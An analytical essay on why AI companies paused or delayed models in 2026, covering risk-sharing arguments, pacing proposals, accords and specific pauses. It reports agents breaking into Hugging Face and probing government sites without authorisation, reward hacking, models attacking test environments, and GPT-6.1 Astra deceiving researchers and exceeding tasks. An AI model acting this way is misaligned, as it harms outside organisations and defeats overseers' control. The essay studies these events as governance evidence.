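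Suppose an attacker needs help from one capable model, and it hardly matters which. The chance of a catastrophic attack this year is 1% if no company offers such a model, 5% if one does, 5.2% if two do and 5.3% if three do. Two companies each refuse to add more than 0.5 percentage points of risk. Neither would release a model first, because that would add 4 points. But if a third company with no such rule releases its model, one of the two can then release its own, which adds 0.2 points, and the other can follow, adding 0.1.

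No company then has a reason to withdraw its model. If the careless company withdrew its model, the risk would fall only from 5.3% to 5.2%, so it too could now say that its model makes almost no difference. But together the three companies have raised the risk by 4.3 percentage points.

The next generation of models starts from this higher level. A model that raises the risk from 5.3% to 5.7% adds 0.4 percentage points, so it passes the test. After ten such steps the risk is 9.3%, even though no careful company has broken its rule.

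A company that weighs safety against other goals can defend each decision to release a model, because withholding it would mean giving up a lot to make the world only slightly safer. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this kind of reasoning was a moral mistake. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Someone who accepts this still has to decide what one company should do when the others won't stop. A limit on the total risk from all companies would solve this problem, but somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among them. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's Appendix A both make a company's duties depend on its rivals, but neither limits the total risk.

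### Attempts at a shared limit, 2025–2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This precondition puts the burden of proof on developers, but the statement is a petition and binds nobody.

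In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is compatible with treating safety as either a balance or a constraint, because the employees wanted the ability to slow down but did not name a condition for using it.

In September, Amodei proposed building AI at a "balanced rate", and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each frontier company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei describes the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators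 sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei was more specific in his November essay. In a passage Lifland quotes, he proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself.

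The waiting period is a constraint on timing, since no benefit would entitle a company to shorten it. But it isn't a safety requirement, because Anthropic's rule lets the company use the model for this research after 14 days even if it has learned nothing reassuring about the model. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block releases, internal use and training that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". If Congress passed such a law, it could create a real duty to stop.

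On 29 September, between the two essays, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated" (quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). A company could satisfy this wording by fixing a problem without pausing training.

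NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, summed up the mood by presenting trust and innovation as complements that "are not in conflict." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers promise to implement mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Most promises leave out those stages. But no clause specifies when a developer must use the mechanism, so a company could keep its promise without ever shutting down a model. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government could later add a duty to stop.

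Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration has no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. (She counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each.)

| Text | Main framing | What would have to stop? | Whom does it bind now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Precondition | Development of superintelligence | Nobody |
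| Employee letter | Compatible with either | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amodei's September essay | Balance | Nothing | Anthropic, on outside evaluators |
| Amodei's November essay | Mixed | Any model the government blocks; use of new models to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Anthropic, for its 14-day trial |
| White House accord | Complement | Nothing | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Paris Call | Mostly complement | Nothing, but developers must be able to shut models down | The signatories, voluntarily |

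The two texts with a general duty to stop are a petition and a proposed law. Neither of the two texts that companies signed together contains such a duty, so they are weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, sees the same decline in the international summits, where declarations have become broader and commitments less substantial.

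### Do pacing proposals protect incumbents?

Critics have accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can more easily afford auditors, evaluators and risk assessments, and slower development might keep today's leading companies ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law partly aims to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

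The objection is weaker against the waiting period. The rule would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would delay the leader most and give followers a chance to catch up. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the proposed law would also cover only companies at or near the frontier. It would not harm a small firm selling software built on someone else's model, but it might harm a start-up trying to overtake Anthropic. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the tests and letting an agency choose the evaluators.

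### Are they too weak?

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50. After reading the second, he thinks the proposal was closer to 85, and he himself thinks the driver should stop.

Two groups have estimated how much time the proposals would gain. Lifland considers when AI could do all AI research and, later, nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock consider when superintelligence would arrive (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

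| Measure | Lifland: AI research | Lifland: white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay that greatly affects a company's competitive position may therefore do little for safety if the company continues its other research.

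Both groups rely on models from the AI Futures Project, which publishes Lifland's work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that his figures are highly uncertain. But Amodei wanted "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, and on these estimates a 60-day wait falls well short of that. An agency could lengthen the wait, and Lifland, who supports the idea, recommends doing so. He would also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which he prefers to blocking models at capability thresholds.

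### Would China comply?

One reason Amodei gives for not pausing is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parekh reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China did not slow down at all, the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up about a third of a twelve-month lead, or more than two-thirds of a six-month one.

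Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also slow China down, for example by tightening controls on chips. That may be enough for a delay of a few months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long the safety work will take.

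Nobody knows whether China would accept such an agreement. Reddy describes a self-sustaining cycle of mistrust in which insecure states invest in AI, which makes other states insecure. The same insecurity makes them all unwilling to accept binding rules, and weak rules reassure none of them. In a stag hunt between governments, believing that China won't comply would be enough to make the United States continue developing AI, and China could reason the same way. The two countries have begun with a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

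Lifland proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is a conditional promise in which one side moves first. If the talks failed after six months and Chinese developers had worked at full speed throughout, the United States would have lost at least half its lead.

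## What led companies to pause in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed parts of their work in 2026, although no rival had promised to do the same. They made at least seven such decisions between April and November, and a written rule clearly required only one of them. Several followed incidents in which AI agents acted on outside organisations' computer systems in ways nobody had authorised.

### Claude Mythos Preview

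In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

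Anthropic had already trained the model and was letting some outsiders use it, so the decision stopped only general release. About two months later, on 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that would send some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both of the RSP's promises to delay are about models that could greatly speed up AI research, so they didn't obviously apply to a model that was good at hacking.

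Managers who weigh benefits against risks could easily have decided, as Anthropic did, to give only some organisations access to the model. Those organisations could start fixing their security flaws before criminals could use the model, and Anthropic gave up less than it would have by withholding it from everyone.

### OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down in the summer

OpenAI cited both an incident and a written threshold for its summer slowdown, but they led it to stop different things.

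Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend monitoring to more of the work.

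Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI did not conclude until the night of 6 August that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so that conclusion can't have caused the earlier pause. OpenAI's September account also links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, although some of the paused training was for Astra.

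OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced a pause in internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted as a precaution because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level. Anthropic had treated its biological threshold the same way in May 2025.

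By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

### How OpenAI decided to resume

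On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so the pause affected other work more. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

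Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. However, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could address vulnerabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes further restrictions on the model's strongest hacking abilities.

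OpenAI could cite better test results for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests, and OpenAI judged that its other safeguards made up for this.

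OpenAI's leaders described safety as a constraint when they explained the slowdown. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This closely resembles Anthropic's promise, in the first version of its RSP, to stop whenever scaling outstripped its ability to comply with its safeguards. In the same post, quoted by SmarterX, Altman expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

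### The pause Anthropic disclosed afterwards

Anthropic initially seemed to disagree with OpenAI about whether to stop. Axios reports that on 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. About two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. If that pause began soon after the incidents, it was still under way or had just ended when Anthropic made its 14 August statement.

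Both statements can be true, because a company may do more than its risk analysis requires. But anyone who relied on the August statement would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing.

The company also tightened its controls. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a system that blocks any model action that looks like an attempt to exploit the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Starting in April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, which suggests that its security effort was growing before the summer's incidents.

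Under the RSP, managers had been expected since April to "strongly consider" pausing to make models safer, even where the firmer promises in Appendix A didn't apply. They may have paused on that basis, though the RSP didn't clearly require it.

### OpenAI's September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several summer incidents involving its agents and federal government websites. Hours later, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It set no end date and expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

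This condition has the form of a constraint, since training had to wait for the safeguards. But whether OpenAI had met it depended on the company's own confidence, which outsiders can't check.

Within days, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (Euronews, 2026) calls the decision a postponement. The difference may be small, because a company can cancel one version and use the same work in a later one.

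The Preparedness Framework may have required OpenAI to withhold the model. The framework has no Critical threshold for deception, but GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, and a more capable successor probably would be too. In September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for such a model must cover unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as misuse by people. A model that ignored its instructions would have had difficulty meeting that standard. This is an inference from the rules, and OpenAI may simply have thought the model was a bad product, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

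### What Anthropic delayed in November

Reports of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November disagreed about whether it had paused a release or delayed training. In the paragraph of his essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model", which would start in January rather than November, at least six weeks late.

A delay to training is easy to confuse with a delay to release, because a model that starts training later will probably come out later. Nolan's report, for example, describes Anthropic as slowing the release of its next model, then explains that the company had pushed back training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among the voluntary safety practices Amodei described, separately from the delay to pretraining. So Anthropic has held back launches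 as well, but the six-week delay was to training.

The delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Anthropic could extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Nolan, dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the preceding months, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others to the same work from the teams that build its models.

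Amodei also gave his reason as a precondition. He wrote that Anthropic had recently decided it "would require a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models. But the company set that standard itself shortly before applying it, and the quoted passage doesn't specify what would meet it.

### The decisions compared

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it or would end it | Did a written policy require it? |
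| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April: Claude Mythos Preview | Leap in hacking ability | General release | About two months, until a similar model was generally available | New safeguards on the similar model | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, July to August: latest models | Hugging Face incident | Some reinforcement learning and some runs with access to tools | Two weeks for reinforcement learning | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Not clearly |
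| OpenAI, August: Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Astra work that didn't meet new controls; release | 27 days until release | Stricter security and better safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer: unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training | Several weeks | Not specified, but it added new controls | Not clearly |
| OpenAI, September: latest models | Incidents involving government websites | Training | No end date announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Not clearly |
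| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Release planned for October | Reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled or postponed it | Not specified | Possibly |
| Anthropic, November: next model | A higher standard chosen by the company | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Apparently not |

The hold on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run belongs in more than one row because both the incident and the threshold contributed to the decision. The company held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it raised its safety and security requirements.

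The companies' statements don't identify who decided. OpenAI's posts say that "we" paused, and Amodei wrote that "we" had decided. Under the written policies, OpenAI's leadership makes such decisions after hearing from its Safety Advisory Group, while Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment. The same executives therefore probably imposed the pauses and judged when to end them.

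### Did constraints lead to the pauses?

If written constraints make companies stop, pauses should follow when a model reaches a published threshold. The Astra case fits this prediction. OpenAI had written the rule before Astra existed, acted within a day of concluding that it might apply, and told the public. But Astra work that met the new controls continued, and OpenAI had to work out during the slowdown what safeguards a Critical model needed.

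The framing hypothesis fits Anthropic less well. The company still paused training after moving its policy from constraint towards balance in February, although that change might have been expected to make it pause less often. It paused some training in the summer and, nine months after dropping its firmer promise, delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. That delay was the longest training pause of definite length that either company had announced.

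The balance framing can explain this too. In the earlier worked example, a manager who weighs risks against benefits switches from release to delay when the estimated loss from a catastrophe rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Amodei's estimate of the danger seems to have risen similarly. In his September essay, he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the risks required more prudence, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A manager who delays for that reason could switch back to release if the benefits of the next model looked large enough.

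Amodei still rejects a general pause, writing in the November essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This is compatible with delaying one training run, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and doing research in the meantime. But two of his reasons, AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, also count against a longer delay. He doesn't say how long a delay would have to be before they outweighed the gain in safety.

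Companies described safety as a constraint in nearly all these decisions, whether or not a rule required them to pause, so the wording of an announcement reveals little about how a company decided. A company that has just chosen to stop has every reason to describe safety this way. Most of the 2026 cases can't show what a company does when a requirement applies and it would rather continue, which is a harder test.

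Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, distinguished choosing to pause from having to. After the summer pauses, he told Nolan that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Astra's slowdown was at least somewhat predictable because anyone could read the threshold beforehand, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted a six-week delay from its RSP.

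### Incidents, and when people learned of them

Incidents explain the timing of the summer pauses better than the companies' view of safety as a balance or a constraint does. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic paused training after its own incidents. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model may learn to earn a reward in ways its developers didn't intend. So pausing such training was a sensible response, even if the companies also had other motives.

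The September halt is harder to explain. The incidents happened in the summer, but OpenAI did not stop training until September, hours after disclosing its review. Perhaps it had just discovered how serious they were. Condon reports that the agents did not appear to have disclosed nonpublic information, but that OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the federal agencies involved. The company might also have tolerated the problem for longer if nobody else had known about it.

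Incidents don't explain the restricted release of Mythos, which came months before them, or the Astra slowdown, since Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei also denied that an incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the November delay.

Amodei's denial of a security incident doesn't rule out every unannounced cause. According to Nolan, rumours spread in the industry that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, although some experts thought the claims were overblown. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said they had found weaknesses and told the government, but that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. A discovery isn't a security incident, so it could have influenced the delay without making Amodei's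 statement false. It would also have given Anthropic a good reason to guard its weights more closely. But there is no direct evidence that it influenced the delay.

In the same episode, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They instead restricted access to their findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

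### Legal exposure

OpenAI had a legal reason to follow its own rule on Astra. California could have fined the company for ignoring a Critical threshold after announcing that a model might have reached it. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and a flagship model can be worth far more, so the fine is too small to explain the slowdown by itself.

Lawsuits might have worried OpenAI more. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). The suit came too late to cause any of OpenAI's pauses, but the company's lawyers could have expected something like it in July. If OpenAI had kept training in the same way, a second incident would have been much harder to defend in court.

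Legal exposure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's November delay. The company could have continued training without breaking a clear promise in its RSP. Announcing the delay even created a small legal risk, because the company's shares were now publicly traded and investors could sue if it had misled them.

### Politics

The White House opposed slowing down. The day after OpenAI's September halt was announced, the Associated Press reported President Trump's remark that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Lawmakers and technology experts wanted companies to slow down, but a company that only wanted to please the president would have been unlikely to stop training that week. Restricting Mythos had not protected Anthropic from government suspicion either. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on the day Astra came out, according to Semafor.

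Politics explains November better. The Democrats had won the midterm elections, and Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his proposals for legislation, and he describes the company's voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". By his own account, then, the delay was partly an argument for the law he wants. It could still be sincere, since someone who wants a rule for everyone may try to show that it is practical. But Anthropic had a reason to announce a delay then even if the risk had not changed.

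One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end around when the new Congress met, and worried that the delay was a trick. The timing is weak evidence of a trick, because almost any short delay announced at the end of November would end near the start of the next Congress.

### Computing costs

A company could also delay training because it needs its chips for something else. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it took to run the models being monitored. Some training runs might then have to wait even if nobody thought they were dangerous.

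But the extra monitoring was itself a safety measure, so in this case the shortage would be a result of caution. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Computing costs also can't explain why the company stopped so soon after the July break-in.

Six weeks without pretraining may cost Anthropic relatively little if it can use its chips to refine existing models or serve customers, but would cost much more if the chips sat idle.

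### Publicity and investors

Both companies had commercial reasons to look careful. Axios noted in August that they were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan wrote that they seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. Anthropic's offering, completed in November, raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay. Its shares rose roughly 7% when it announced its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading.

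Anthropic also faced public criticism. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on AI that builds better versions of itself, according to Nolan. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A delay, along with moving more than 100 employees to safety work, was a natural response.

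Publicity is a poor explanation for some of the other cases. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after the fact, which suggests it wasn't seeking credit. News that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before its annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company trying to impress developers would probably have preferred to show them a new model. OpenAI may have thought that releasing a model that had deceived the company's researchers would look worse, especially after weeks of criticism, but even then it was responding to a real fault in the model.

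Employees may have mattered more than investors. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in late July, and their companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. It appeared after the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have prompted OpenAI's immediate restrictions. But it could have made them easier to extend, because managers who kept a run on hold knew that many of their own researchers wanted more time.

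### Can outsiders recognise a safety pause?

All these explanations rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. Suppose a company plans to start pretraining on 20 November, but a shipment of chips arrives late and it can't begin until January. It could truthfully announce that training will start six weeks late and that it will use the time to improve security. Outsiders would see no new model and a statement about caution, just as they would if the company had delayed for safety.

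In reply to StanislavKrym, a commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computing power for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic hadn't published a plan to start in November that a delay could be measured against.

Others in the discussion thought a fake delay was unlikely. One argued that an employee would probably expose it, given how publicly Amodei had announced the delay. Another argued that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for little gain. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff moving from capabilities research to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern Anthropic's motives and can't be used to check its schedule.

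The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could compare training plans from before the decision with how the company used its chips afterwards, and report whether a safety requirement had delayed a run that was otherwise ready. They could do this without revealing anything about the model's design.

Anthropic's decision in January will provide more evidence. If the company extends the six-week delay because its security is still inadequate, the delay will be harder to dismiss as a scheduling matter. If it starts on time without publishing the standard it set itself, outsiders won't know whether it started because the work was finished or because the six weeks were over.
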